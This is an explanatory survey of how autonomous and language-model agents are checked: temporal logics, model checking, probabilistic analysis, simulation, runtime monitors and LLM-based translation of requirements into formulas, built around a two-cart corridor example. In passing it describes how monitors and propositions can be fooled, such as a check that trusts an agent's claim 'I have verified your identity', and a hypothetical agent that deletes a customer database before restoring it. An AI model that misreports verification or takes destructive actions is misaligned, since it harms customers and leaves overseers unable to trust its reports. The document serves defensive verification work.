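# Formal verification, simulation and logic-based reasoning for checking autonomous agents

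## What it means to check an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions without a person deciding each one. A warehouse cart that decides when to set off is an agent, and so is a chatbot with permission to book flights. Several agents acting in shared surroundings make up a multi-agent system. Checking an agent means finding out whether its behaviour will meet some requirement, ideally before it does any damage.

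Researchers on multi-agent systems check autonomous agents in three main ways. They prove properties of the agent's program or a mathematical description of the agent (formal verification), run the agent in an artificial setting (simulation), or use logic to work out what it will do from its rules and plans. Much of this work assumes that a programmer wrote the agent's rules. Many agents now run on neural networks or large language models, whose behaviour comes from training, and much of the older work needs changes before it applies to them.

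### Two carts and a corridor

A toy example is enough to define the terms. Carts A and B wait at opposite ends of a one-lane corridor, and each has to get through. A cart is waiting (W), in the corridor (C) or done (D). At each step, every waiting cart either waits or goes, and the carts act simultaneously. A cart alone in the corridor is done one step later. If both are in the corridor, they have collided and stay there.

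These rules are a formal model, which is a mathematical description of a system's states and moves. A state is everything the model records about the system at one moment. Here that is just the positions of the two carts, so CW means that A is in the corridor and B is waiting. Each cart has three possible positions, so there are nine states.

| State | States that can come next |
|---|---|
| WW | WW, CW, WC, CC |
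| CW | DW, DC |
| WC | WD, CD |
| DW | DW, DC |
| WD | WD, CD |
| DC | DD |
| CD | DD |
| DD | DD |
| CC | CC |

From WW, the carts can reach all nine states within three steps. A trace is a sequence of states that the system goes through, such as WW, CW, DW, DC, DD. An agent's environment is everything outside the agent that it can observe or affect, so cart A's environment is the corridor and cart B.

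A specification is the requirement, written precisely enough for a machine to check, often in temporal logic (a logic for statements about what happens when). The specification for the carts has two parts. "The carts never reach CC" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. "Both carts are eventually done" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. The trace WW, CC violates the safety property after one step, and no later step can undo the violation. If both carts wait forever, the trace violates the liveness property, but no finite part of it can show this because the carts might still go later. A specification with only safety properties is usually too weak, since two carts with flat batteries would satisfy the safety property here without ever finishing.

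Suppose a programmer gives both carts the rule "go if the corridor is empty". In WW, both carts see an empty corridor and go, which results in CC. This trace violates the specification, and when a checker returns such a trace, it is called a counterexample. A better rule lets A go at once and makes B wait until A is done. It allows only the five-state trace above, which meets both requirements.

A checker is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Soundness alone isn't enough, since a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. A more realistic example is a checker that ignores timing and rejects any rules under which both carts ever enter the corridor. It is sound for the no-collision requirement, because carts that never both enter can't collide. It is incomplete, because it also rejects the rule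 under which B waits for A, which prevents collisions too. Designers of real tools often accept this kind of incompleteness because no algorithm can settle every such question about every program.

### Three answers to "is it safe?"

A proof covers every behaviour of the formal model. If the model has only nine states, anyone can search them all by hand. Model checking automates this search, and its persistent problem is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gets bigger.

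A proof about the formal model can miss a collision in the real warehouse. Suppose A goes at once and B goes one step later. The only trace is WW, CW, DC, DD, which never reaches CC, so a checker will correctly report that no collision can occur in the model. But the carts start at opposite ends of the corridor, so A comes out exactly where B is going in, and on a real warehouse floor they would meet head-on in the doorway. The proof is valid, but the formal model doesn't include the doorway.

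Simulation samples the behaviour of the system or a copy of it. Suppose each waiting cart tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go. From WW, four outcomes are equally likely: nobody moves, A enters, B enters, or both enter. A collision happens only if both carts enter on the first step in which anyone moves, so it happens in one run out of three. The probability that ten simulated runs all miss it is (2/3)¹⁰, about 1.7%. If the coins are replaced with a timing fault that causes a collision in one run out of a thousand, a hundred simulated runs will show no collision about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), so such a result hardly distinguishes the faulty carts from sound ones. However, simulation can use the real software, including software for which nobody knows how to write a faithful formal model.

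A runtime monitor is a program that checks a trace against the specification while the agent acts. It checks only the behaviour that actually happens, and it doesn't require a theory of how the agent decides. A monitor that reads only the carts' positions will report CC at the moment of the crash. To prevent the crash, it has to read both "go" commands before the carts move and block one of them, which is enforcement. A trace with no violations is no evidence about situations that the carts didn't meet during that run.

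### Why agents needed methods of their own

Computer scientists were already checking circuits and programs against specifications in the early 1980s. Interest in agents grew from the mid-1980s, according to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026). Wooldridge (2026) recalls in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* that the field began with the idea of a team of experts solving together what none could solve alone. It later widened to cover everything that comes up when AI systems interact. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties expected of an agent in the classic literature: autonomy, timely reaction to changes, initiative in pursuing goals, and the ability to deal with other agents.

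An agent's goals and partial knowledge both cause problems for a checker built for circuits. An agent with a goal chooses among plans and sometimes ought to give up, so the checker has to test whether it persists and quits at the right times. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that tries every reasonable route between two cities and then stops, rather than booking a flight from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. An agent also has partial knowledge. The "go if the corridor is empty" rule fails because neither cart can see what the other is about to do.

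An agent may also face opponents. If another company runs cart B, it is useful to check what cart A can guarantee whatever B does. A can rule out a collision by staying put, but it can't guarantee a safe crossing by itself.

### What a checker can read

A checker can read the rules of a hand-written agent. Bădică and colleagues call the rule-based systems of the 1980s a "glass box" because a developer can trace each conclusion back through explicit facts and if-then rules. BDI agents, which a programmer equips with explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions, belong to the same tradition. According to Dignum and Dignum, this explicitness lets a verifier test logically whether an agent's actions fit its goals. But rule-based systems are brittle, because they can't handle situations their developers didn't foresee.

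A learned policy is a rule, produced by training, for choosing actions, and it usually takes the form of a neural network. A checker with access to the network can read every number in it and compute its output for any input, but no particular number means "give way to the other cart". A policy for the two carts has only nine possible inputs, so a checker could tabulate its choices and recover something as readable as a hand-written rule. A policy that takes in camera images has far too many possible inputs for this.

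A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions and call software tools. Its instructions are ordinary prose, and its maker may keep the model's weights private. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that identical prompts can lead to different runs, and it recommends judging whether the agent reached the right final state, with checkpoints along the way for complicated tasks. This is reasonable for grading quality but a poor test of a safety property, which concerns the whole trace. For example, an agent that deletes a customer database and then restores it from a backup ends in the right state despite the deletion.

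Most of what a checker can still read lies outside the language model. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) divides such a system into eight components, including the set of available operations and a list of which operations each agent may use. One of its examples, a research system called Glia, has a supervisor agent whose list is empty. If the surrounding software enforces that list, the supervisor will never run a command, whatever text the language model produces. A checker can establish this without examining the language model.

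### Borrowed words

Builders of language-model systems talk freely about agents, goals, beliefs and coordination. Earlier research on agents defined these terms and based its proofs on the definitions. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025), a position paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argues that the newer systems have adopted the vocabulary without its foundations.

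La Malfa and colleagues also criticise the treatment of social behaviour. Developers mostly train language models alone, to answer users, and then use prompts to assign them roles. The researchers cite a survey that attributed 37% of failures in such systems to misalignment or poor coordination between agents. They add that some so-called multi-agent systems amount to a majority vote among copies.

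They also object to how researchers set up environments and timing. Most of the roughly 110 papers whose environments they classified assume a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Language models don't behave deterministically, in many cases even on settings meant to remove randomness. Agents also usually take turns or run in parallel batches, whereas real concurrent agents act whenever they are ready. The survey found only 22 works that deal explicitly with such asynchronous interaction, while one public list of the literature has more than 1,400 articles. Having agents communicate in free-form English adds ambiguity, since "a car is coming" can be a remark or a warning. Their last objection is to claims of emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that no single member shows. Of more than 60 papers that mention it, only a few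 define a way to measure it.

A proof can cover random behavior, but it needs a list of what can happen next. WW has four possible successors in the table above, and a checker follows all of them. We have no such list for an agent that may write any text to any other agent.

La Malfa and colleagues want structured message languages for routine exchanges, and formal planners alongside language models so that some plans come with guarantees. Dignum and Dignum go further, proposing to start from a traditional agent and use a language model for particular parts. They argue that a wrong action is often worse than none, because other agents may build on it for many steps before anyone notices. They also admit that their own community communicated its results poorly.

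Wooldridge, who co-wrote the position paper, sounds more positive about the new systems when speaking alone. In the abstract of his keynote at AAMAS 2026, the older field's main conference, he asks what three decades of research can teach the builders of language-model agents, but he also credits language models with giving "new life to our old dream". He writes that Google DeepMind's co-Scientist has exactly the structure that researchers imagined decades ago. He gave the fullest account of the lessons in a talk in Singapore that January. According to IAS@NTU's *Rethinking Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Large Language Models*, he traced today's designs back to earlier work on shared data structures and specialised cooperating agents, and warned that errors and misunderstandings can spread along loose chains of agents. Audience members asked how to find the point of failure when such a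 chain breaks.

Builders have mostly answered the critics indirectly. The position paper sets out their likely defence: a central program that hands out tasks is enough, most practical jobs don't need open environments, and memory and reliability will improve. Akhbari, who works at Amazon, doesn't cite the paper but comes closest to a considered reply. Akhbari writes that the old concepts remain useful as labels, but "not for the soundness theorems they were designed to support". A language model with a long prompt has no structured store of beliefs from which to derive anything, so one can measure the distribution of its runs instead. Akhbari thus accepts the critics' main premise but not their remedy. Akhbari's definitions also strengthen the complaint about terminology. They require an agent to have a private memory that lasts from turn to turn, so AI Scientist-v2, which writes whole research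 papers, contains only one agent.

The criticism about timing is dated. The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system waited for each batch of helpers to finish, but *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers working concurrently for 28.7 hours on a mathematical proof. They claimed tasks and logged finished work in a shared database built to handle simultaneous writes. This gave them a structured environment similar to the shared data structures of the older field.

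Those thousand agents had a single goal and a boss, though. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that "true multiagent systems are still in their infancy". It reports that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools, but have trouble when they meet as peers with goals of their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation in four simulated settings, such as a shared computing budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. For the food orders, software that stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again. The software enforces a safety property, "no order before reading", from outside the language model.

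## Writing the requirement as a formula

A plain-English requirement such as "the carts never collide" has to be written as a formula before a checker can use it. The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. LTL has only a handful of operators, but it is still easy to write a formula that looks right and means something else, and the checker will then prove the wrong requirement.

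### Linear temporal logic

LTL starts from atomic propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false in each state. For the carts, these could be waitA, inA and doneA, and the same three for B. A labelling function specifies which propositions hold in each state. In CW, for example, inA and waitB hold. Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and with operators about time. The examples below are all true at the start of the trace WW, CW, DW, DC, DD, with DD then repeating forever.

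| Operator | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds in the next state | X inA |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that | waitB U doneA |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or later | F doneB |
| G p (always) | p holds now and in every later state | G ¬(inA ∧ inB) |

Next and until are enough to define the other two, since F p is short for "true U p" and G p is short for ¬F ¬p. Operators can be nested, and their order matters. G F charging means a robot keeps coming back to its charger, while F G charging means it eventually plugs in and never leaves.

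The first two requirements are now short:

- The carts never collide: G ¬(inA ∧ inB)
- Both carts eventually finish: F doneA ∧ F doneB

One could also write the second as F (doneA ∧ doneB), which requires a single moment at which both are done. The two versions are equivalent here only because a cart that is done stays done.

The third requirement is that a customer-service agent issues no refund before it has verified the customer's identity. The formula is ¬refund W verified, where W means "weak until": p W q holds if p U q holds or if p holds forever. The ordinary until, U, is too strong here because it requires verification to happen eventually, so a customer who only asks about opening hours and is never verified would cause a violation. Specialists differ on which operator to use. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and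 colleagues, 2026) lists common patterns for robot instructions, and its "avoid until" pattern uses the strong version where a standard catalogue from 1999 uses the weak one.

LTL formulas are evaluated on infinite traces, but a customer-service chat ends. The finite-trace version, LTLf, applies the same operators to finite traces. G p then means that p holds in every state up to and including the last, F p means that p holds in at least one of those states, and X p is false in the last state because no state follows it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses LTLf to define when an agent's plan is safe, since a plan is a finite list of actions. Switching to LTLf can change what a formula means. For example, G F charging only requires the robot to be charging in the last state. A finite trace can also violate "both carts eventually finish"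 under LTLf, so anyone who cuts off the log too early will wrongly classify a slow cart as faulty.

### All paths or some path

A system meets an LTL formula if every one of its traces does. Other requirements concern what is still possible at a given point, and Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced computation tree logic (CTL) in 1981 to express them. In CTL, every temporal operator comes with A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path"). The no-collision requirement becomes AG ¬(inA ∧ inB), and the refund requirement becomes A[¬refund W verified].

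The second requirement shows the difference. In the nine-state table, EF (doneA ∧ doneB) holds at WW because the carts can finish. AF (doneA ∧ doneB) fails because they can also collide or wait forever. A useful formula in between is AG EF (doneA ∧ doneB), which means that the carts can still finish from any state they reach. It fails because there is no way out of CC. If CC is removed from the table, the formula holds, even though the carts may still never finish. LTL can't express this requirement, and CTL can't express F G charging. A larger logic called CTL* contains both LTL and CTL.

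### Knowledge, correct behaviour and obligation

Neither logic can express what an agent knows or ought to do, and expressing what a cart can guarantee against an opponent takes another kind of operator. *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking* (Raimondi and Lomuscio, 2005) adds operators for knowledge and correct behaviour to CTL. Each agent has a local state, which is its own part of the overall state. Agent i knows p, written Kᵢ p, if p holds in every reachable state in which i has the same local state as now.

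Suppose cart A can see only its own position and whether the corridor is empty. It can't distinguish WW, where B is waiting, from WD, where B has finished. Let goA mean that A is about to enter, and consider this requirement:

AG (goA → K_A ¬waitB)

If A goes in WD, nothing bad happens, and that step doesn't violate the plain temporal formula AG (goA → ¬waitB). But it violates the knowledge formula, because A couldn't tell whether B was waiting. Plain temporal logic can't express this difference, because knowledge depends on other states that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. To meet the requirement, the designer has to give A a better sensor or a signal from B.

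For correct behaviour, Raimondi and Lomuscio divide each agent's local states into correct and faulty ones. Oᵢ p means that p holds in every reachable state in which agent i is in a correct local state. For the customer-service agent, one could write:

O_agent (refunded → verified)

A programmer can imitate this simple case in plain temporal logic by adding a proposition "faulty" and writing AG (¬faulty → (refunded → verified)). That trick doesn't work for knowledge that relies on someone else's correct behaviour. In the example that Raimondi and Lomuscio use, a sender keeps transmitting a bit over an unreliable line until it gets an acknowledgement. They check whether a sender with an acknowledgement always knows that the receiver knows the bit:

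AG (recack → K_S (K_R (bit=0) ∨ K_R (bit=1)))

This holds even if the receiver sometimes forgets to acknowledge, but it fails if the receiver may acknowledge a bit that never arrived. It holds again if K_S is replaced by an operator for what the sender knows assuming that the receiver is working correctly. Their checker, MCMAS, confirmed these results in about 0.05 seconds per formula.

They warn that Oᵢ doesn't express an obligation. The standard logic of obligation has an operator, here written Ob, under which p is obligatory if it holds in every ideal alternative to the present situation. For example:

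G (overcharged → Ob (F refund))

The plain formula G (overcharged → F refund) requires the refund to arrive. The formula with Ob requires only that the agent have a duty to pay, which can be true of an agent that never does. Separating the duty from the payment also makes it possible to write rules for what the agent must do after a breach, such as reporting it to a manager. But using Ob means somebody has to decide which alternatives are ideal. The standard logic also makes every logical truth obligatory, which is odd.

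### How a formula goes wrong

A formula can hold vacuously, meaning that it is true even though the system never shows the behaviour it was written to check. For example, carts that never collide satisfy G (collision → F alarm) even if the alarm is not connected. A vacuity test replaces part of the formula with something that ought to make it fail. If G (collision → false) also passes, no collision occurred, so the original result does not show whether the alarm works. The tester can then build a version of the system in which collisions happen and check the alarm there.

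A cruder test uses only the formula and rejects it if every trace satisfies it or none does. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a translator from English that includes this test. About 86% of the formulas passed, but only 28% were equivalent to the intended one. The translator uses a language model from 2022, so 28% is a poor guide to what is possible now, but the gap still shows that passing the test is weak evidence that a formula is correct.

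A formula can also omit a case. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six language models to translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. One requirement permits a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. GPT-5 mini wrote:

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

Here a means that automatic mode is selected and p means that the override is permitted. When e is true, the left side is false, so the implication is true whatever p is. A system that permits the override in the forbidden situation therefore passes. The missing half is something like G ((e ∨ h) → X ¬p). On average, the six language models got this requirement right in only 17% of attempts. Another requirement is that only the person who started a call can talk, while everyone else listens. Many formulas covered only the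 talker or only the listeners, and 27% were correct.

Example traces are a cheap way to find omissions. The author writes down a few short traces, decides from the English whether each is acceptable, and only then evaluates the formula. For the refund requirement:

| What happens in the chat | Acceptable? | ¬refund U verified | ¬refund W verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent verifies, then refunds | Yes | Pass | Pass |
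| Agent refunds, then verifies | No | Fail | Fail |
| Agent answers a question, chat ends | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Agent verifies Ann, Bob takes over the chat, agent refunds Bob | No | Pass | Pass |

The third row shows why weak until is better. The fourth shows that both formulas are wrong, because one successful check allows refunds for everybody. A separate formula for each customer, such as ¬refund_Bob W verified_Bob, fixes this.

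Even a correct formula is reliable only if the software sets its propositions, such as "verified", correctly. If the software sets "verified" to true whenever the agent calls the identity-checking tool, the proposition will be true even when the tool returns "no match". It is worse still to set it to true because the agent wrote "I have verified your identity". Vacuity tests and example traces written in terms of "verified" won't catch either error, because neither checks how the proposition is set.

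A tester can catch it by running the checker on a deliberately broken system, such as a copy of the agent that pays out after a failed identity check. If the copy passes, the formula or the definition of one of its propositions is wrong. The same test works for the carts. If the tester removes the rule that makes B wait, the no-collision formula should fail.

It also helps to have a second person review the propositions, preferably someone who handles refunds. That person should write down what would make "verified" true before looking at the author's definition. Newcomb and Ochoa found that language models often word propositions badly. This was the second most common fault in their study, after missing parts of the requirement. Some models defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two separate propositions, which allows a checker to consider states in which both are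 true. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest supplying the propositions in advance, though this means more work for the developer.

### Translation by language models

Few people can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried having language models write it. Early results were poor. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models translate task descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A PDDL problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal, and a program called a planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were syntactically valid and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the task in the prompt. The best fine-tuned language model reached 34.2%.

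To decide which files were correct, the researchers turned each one into a graph of objects and facts, added any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the graph could be matched to the reference answer's. This method accepts different wordings of the same problem. Many of the failures were about dialect rather than meaning, because the language models kept adding object types that the given planning domain didn't have. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored those types.

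These numbers are now out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested language models on about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of automatic repair. GPT-5.5 got 93% right without a worked example in the prompt and 98% with one. Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right with or without the example. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 27% without it and 42% with it. A few months earlier, Dantas and colleagues had cited the 2024 figures when they called specification the bottleneck for safe agents, but that particular evidence no longer holds for the best language models.

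The true error rate is unknown for the harder problems, which involve durations and quantities. On these, 93–100% of the two stronger language models' files passed the automatic checks, but only 7–25% matched the reference file. The matching test rejects some valid alternatives. When Opus 4.7 was given the Planetarium problems without a worked example, all of its answers were correct, but the same test rejected 23% of them.

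For LTL, the fairest scoring method is formal equivalence: two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same traces satisfy both, and software can decide this. Schön and colleagues used it on three sets of English instructions:

| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 678 robot instructions | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| 1,992 sentences with nested conditions | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

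Those are good scores for single sentences, but real systems have many requirements. If each of ten formulas has a 91% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 39% (0.91¹⁰). The English in these tests is also more regular than what a customer or manager would write. For instance, a language model paraphrased the rover commands, and the researchers note that instructions written by people are scarce.

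Two formulas can be checked for equivalence only if they use the same propositions. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) covers a logic of what groups of agents can achieve, and its translations may name propositions freely. This makes formal comparison ill-posed, so the study uses a language model to judge the translations.

### Translating in steps

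Interactive translation shows the user which phrase in the requirement each part of the formula translates. The best-known tool, nl2spec, has a language model produce a small dictionary of these pairs alongside the formula. For the refund requirement, it might pair "no refund" with ¬refund, "before" with W, and "verified identity" with the proposition "verified". A user who spots a wrong entry can correct it without rewriting the whole formula.

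Hierarchical translation uses the language model for only part of the work. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, found that GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the propositions in 112 aerospace requirements but combined them correctly in only 49 of those requirements. In their system, a language model breaks each sentence into a tree of conditions, time relations and propositions, and fixed rules turn the tree into a formula. The system translated 88.4% of real aerospace requirements correctly, and every formula was well formed.

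An older approach treats translation as classification. NL2LTL, a 2023 software package, identifies which standard pattern an instruction follows and fills in the blanks. Schön and colleagues have returned to this idea with a classifier small enough to run on a robot. It answers fixed questions such as "must the robot never go to a certain place?" For nested sentences, it instead chooses the formula's symbols level by level, from the outside in. It scored 80.0%, 66.3% and 95.4% on the three test sets. Its output is always well formed, but a wrong choice near the top of a nested formula affects every choice below it.

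All of these methods still need someone who can recognise a correct answer, and even experts make mistakes. Ma and colleagues discuss a requirement that a navigation system compute an angle in a particular way "unless" it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. They fault GPT-4o for leaving out the until operator. But their reference formula uses strong until, which on the standard reading requires one of those two events to happen eventually. "Unless" doesn't imply that, so the reference formula seems to contain the same mistake as ¬refund U verified.

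Translating the formula back into English helps people who can't read logic check it. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses language models to do this and to score how well the result matches the original instruction. But "no refund until the agent has verified the customer's identity" is a natural paraphrase of both the strong and the weak version. Language models can also be poor reviewers. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their automatic critic's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. The critic had rejected 8 of 17 faithful translations and accepted 3 of 7 unfaithful ones. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, and a stronger model might do better. But no translator or reviewer that works only from the sentence about refunds can be expected to find the problem with Bob, because the sentence never mentions a second customer.

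## Searching every behaviour of a formal model

Clarke and Emerson developed model checking in 1981, alongside CTL, and Queille and Sifakis discovered it independently a year later. *Model Checking* (Clarke and Lerda, 2007) describes the standard algorithm for CTL. The two-cart system is small enough that the algorithm can be run by hand.

### Backwards from the collision

The algorithm labels each state with the parts of the formula that hold there, starting with the smallest parts. "The carts never collide" means that no path leads to a state with both carts in the corridor, so the checker looks for the states from which such a path exists:

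1. Mark every state in which both carts are in the corridor. Only CC qualifies.
2. Mark every state that can move to a marked state. In the nine-state table, CC appears as a next state only in the rows for WW and CC, so this adds WW.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing. WW appears only in its own row, so the search ends here.

The set {WW, CC} is a fixpoint, meaning another round would leave it unchanged. The search has to end because every round except the last adds a state, and there are only nine states. The carts start in WW, so the requirement fails. Following the marked states forward from WW gives the counterexample WW, CC, in which both carts go at the same time.

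Now suppose B may go only once A has left W. Five states remain reachable:

| State | States that can come next |
|---|---|
| WW | WW, CW |
| CW | DW, DC |
| DW | DW, DC |
| DC | DD |
| DD | DD |

Nothing leads to CC any more except CC itself, so the backward search never gets to WW and the safety property holds.

The property "both carts eventually finish" still fails. To check it, the algorithm looks for a path that never reaches DD. It starts with every reachable state except DD and repeatedly removes any state with no successor left in the set. The first round removes DC, which leads only to DD. The second round removes nothing, because WW and DW can each repeat and CW can move to DW. WW remains in the set, and the counterexample is a loop in which A waits forever.

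The checker uses a different search for LTL formulas. It builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate the formula, runs it in step with the formal model, and looks for a trace that both allow. For a liveness property, that trace again ends in a loop.

### Fairness

An engineer might object that no working cart waits forever. A fairness assumption adds this to the check by excluding every path on which a chosen condition eventually stops coming true. If "A is not waiting" and "B is not waiting" must each hold infinitely often, the check excludes paths that loop forever at WW or DW. Every remaining path ends in DD, so the liveness property holds.

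The result depends almost entirely on the assumption, because a cart that leaves W under this rule always finishes. The assumption therefore needs a justification, perhaps a timer that makes a cart go after thirty seconds. A flat battery would make the assumption false. The assumption doesn't fix the original nine-state system, because two collided carts aren't waiting and so still satisfy it. If no path satisfies the assumption, every "on all paths" requirement passes vacuously.

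### What cart A knows

Checking what agents know requires a formal model that specifies what each agent can observe. Interpreted systems do this by giving each agent, including the environment, a set of local states, a set of actions, a protocol listing the actions it may take in each local state, and a function that determines its next local state from all agents' actions.

Suppose A has no corridor sensor, so its local state is only its own position. To check whether A knows in WW that B is waiting, the checker first finds the states in the original nine-state system where B isn't waiting, such as WC. It then discards every state that A can't distinguish from one of those. A's local state is W in both WW and WC, so the checker discards WW, which means A doesn't know there that B is waiting. The counterexample here is the state WC.

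With the rule for B in place, WW is the only reachable state in which A is waiting, so A now knows that B is waiting. This knowledge comes entirely from B's rule, not from a new sensor, and A loses it if B might break the rule.

### Adding probabilities

Return to the carts without the rule, and suppose each waiting cart goes with probability p at each step, independently of the other. Let P be the probability of a collision starting from WW. Either both carts go at once, with probability p², or neither goes, with probability (1 − p)², and they are back where they started. If exactly one goes, they can no longer collide. So:

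P = p² + (1 − p)²P, which gives P = p/(2 − p)

Fair coins (p = 1/2) give the earlier one in three, and p = 0.002 gives exactly 1/999. But the smaller p also raises the average wait until somebody moves, which is 1/(2p − p²) steps, from 1.3 to about 250.

A formal model with a probability on every move is a Markov chain. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve equations like this one for all states at once. They can also check whether a claim such as "the probability of a collision is at most 1/1,000" is true. For p = 0.002 it is false, because the probability is 1/999. Telling 1/999 from 1/1,000 by sampling would take billions of simulated runs.

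Sometimes nobody can put a probability on a choice. For example, another company may run B by a rule we don't know. A Markov decision process leaves such choices open, and the checker computes the best and worst cases. If B always waits until A has gone, the probability of a collision is 0. If B goes on the first step, it collides if A goes too, which has probability p. Waiting longer can't make a collision more likely, so the worst case is p, or 0.002, about twice the probability when both carts choose at random.

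*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of applications. One analysis of the Bluetooth protocol used Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states. More recent work uses the same algorithms to construct a robot's decision rule rather than check an existing one. In a sea trial, underwater vehicles collecting sensor data did better with such rules than with hand-designed ones. The input still has to be a formal model with its choices written out, and *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) reports that neither PRISM nor Storm could verify teams of trained agents that take turns.

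The answer is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. The equation for P assumes that the carts choose independently. If both run the same random-number generator from the same seed, they will always go at the same time and a collision is certain, but a checker given the model with independent choices will still return 1/999.

### State explosion

Two carts have nine combinations of positions, and n carts have 3ⁿ. For twenty carts, that is about 3.5 billion. A table with one bit per combination would take about 440 megabytes, which is manageable. For thirty carts, it would take about 26 terabytes. In a more realistic model, where each cart also has a speed, a battery and a message queue, far fewer carts produce as many combinations.

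Decision diagrams store a set of states without listing its members. For example, twenty carts can be arranged in about 11.5 million ways with at most one in the corridor. A decision diagram branches on the position of one cart at a time and merges branches that have the same continuation. Here it only has to record whether an earlier cart was in the corridor, so fewer than 40 branching points are enough. The checker can then use the diagram to compute a backward step for the whole set at once, rather than state by state.

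The size of the diagram can depend heavily on the order of the carts. For example, suppose the twenty carts are split into pairs and the set contains every state in which partners are in the same position. A diagram that takes partners one after the other has only three cases to keep apart at any point, while one that takes one cart from every pair first has to keep 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases apart before it gets to their partners. Clarke and Lerda warn that for some sets the diagram grows exponentially in any order.

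Bounded model checking looks for a counterexample of a fixed length k. It builds one large formula describing k + 1 states, where the first is a starting state, each can lead to the next in one step, and the last violates the requirement. A satisfiability solver then looks for values that make the formula true. The original carts have a counterexample at k = 1. With the rule for B, every reachable state is within three steps of WW, so finding no counterexample up to k = 3 proves the safety property. For large systems, the known bounds on k are often too high to reach, and the search then ends without a proof.

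Symmetry reduces the number of states to search when agents are interchangeable. If ten identical carts start at each end, we only have to record how many from each end are waiting, in the corridor or done. That leaves 66 possibilities per end and 4,356 in total, instead of 3.5 billion. This reduction no longer works if the requirement or the rules single out a particular cart.

Abstraction merges states whose differences are supposedly irrelevant and keeps every move that any of them had. If the simpler formal model can't violate a safety property, neither can the detailed one, but the simpler model can raise false alarms. Suppose the checker merges C and D for cart A into a single position, "left". Under the rule for B, it then finds a path on which B enters the corridor while A's position is "left", and it can't rule out that A is still inside. Replaying the path in the detailed model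 shows that A is always done by then, so the alarm is false. Counterexample-guided refinement automates this replay and splits a merged state only where a false alarm shows that the difference matters.

### MCMAS and the dining cryptographers

MCMAS, the checker that Raimondi and Lomuscio introduced, combines decision diagrams with interpreted systems. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) give the fullest account of it in *MCMAS*. The checker handles formulas about time, knowledge and what groups of agents can bring about. Imperial College London distributes it as open-source software, most recently as version 1.3.0.

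Its input language, ISPL, follows the definition of an interpreted system closely. Each agent has sections for its variables, actions, protocol and evolution (how its variables change). The heart of B's protocol could be:

```
pos=W and aGone=false : {wait};
pos=W and aGone=true  : {wait, go};
```

An agent's protocol can depend only on what that agent can observe, so B needs a variable, aGone, that records whether A has left. The English rule "B may go only once A has left W" leaves out how B finds out. Anyone who writes the rule in ISPL has to decide this, and a real cart would need a sensor or a radio message.

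The usual benchmark is a puzzle about anonymity. Some cryptographers have had dinner together, and either one of them or their employer has paid. They want to find out whether it was one of them without learning which one. Each tosses a coin and shows it only to the neighbour on the right, so everybody sees two coins. Each then announces whether those two coins are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid says the opposite. If all of them tell the truth, the number of "different" announcements is even, because each coin is compared twice, and if one of them paid and therefore lied, the number is odd.

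Suppose three cryptographers toss heads, tails and tails, and the second cryptographer paid. They announce "different", "same" and "same". An odd number of them said "different", so the first cryptographer knows that a colleague paid. But she can't see the second coin. If it is tails, the second cryptographer lied, and if it is heads, the third did. The two states look the same to her, so she doesn't know who paid. MCMAS checks this for every combination of coins and payers.

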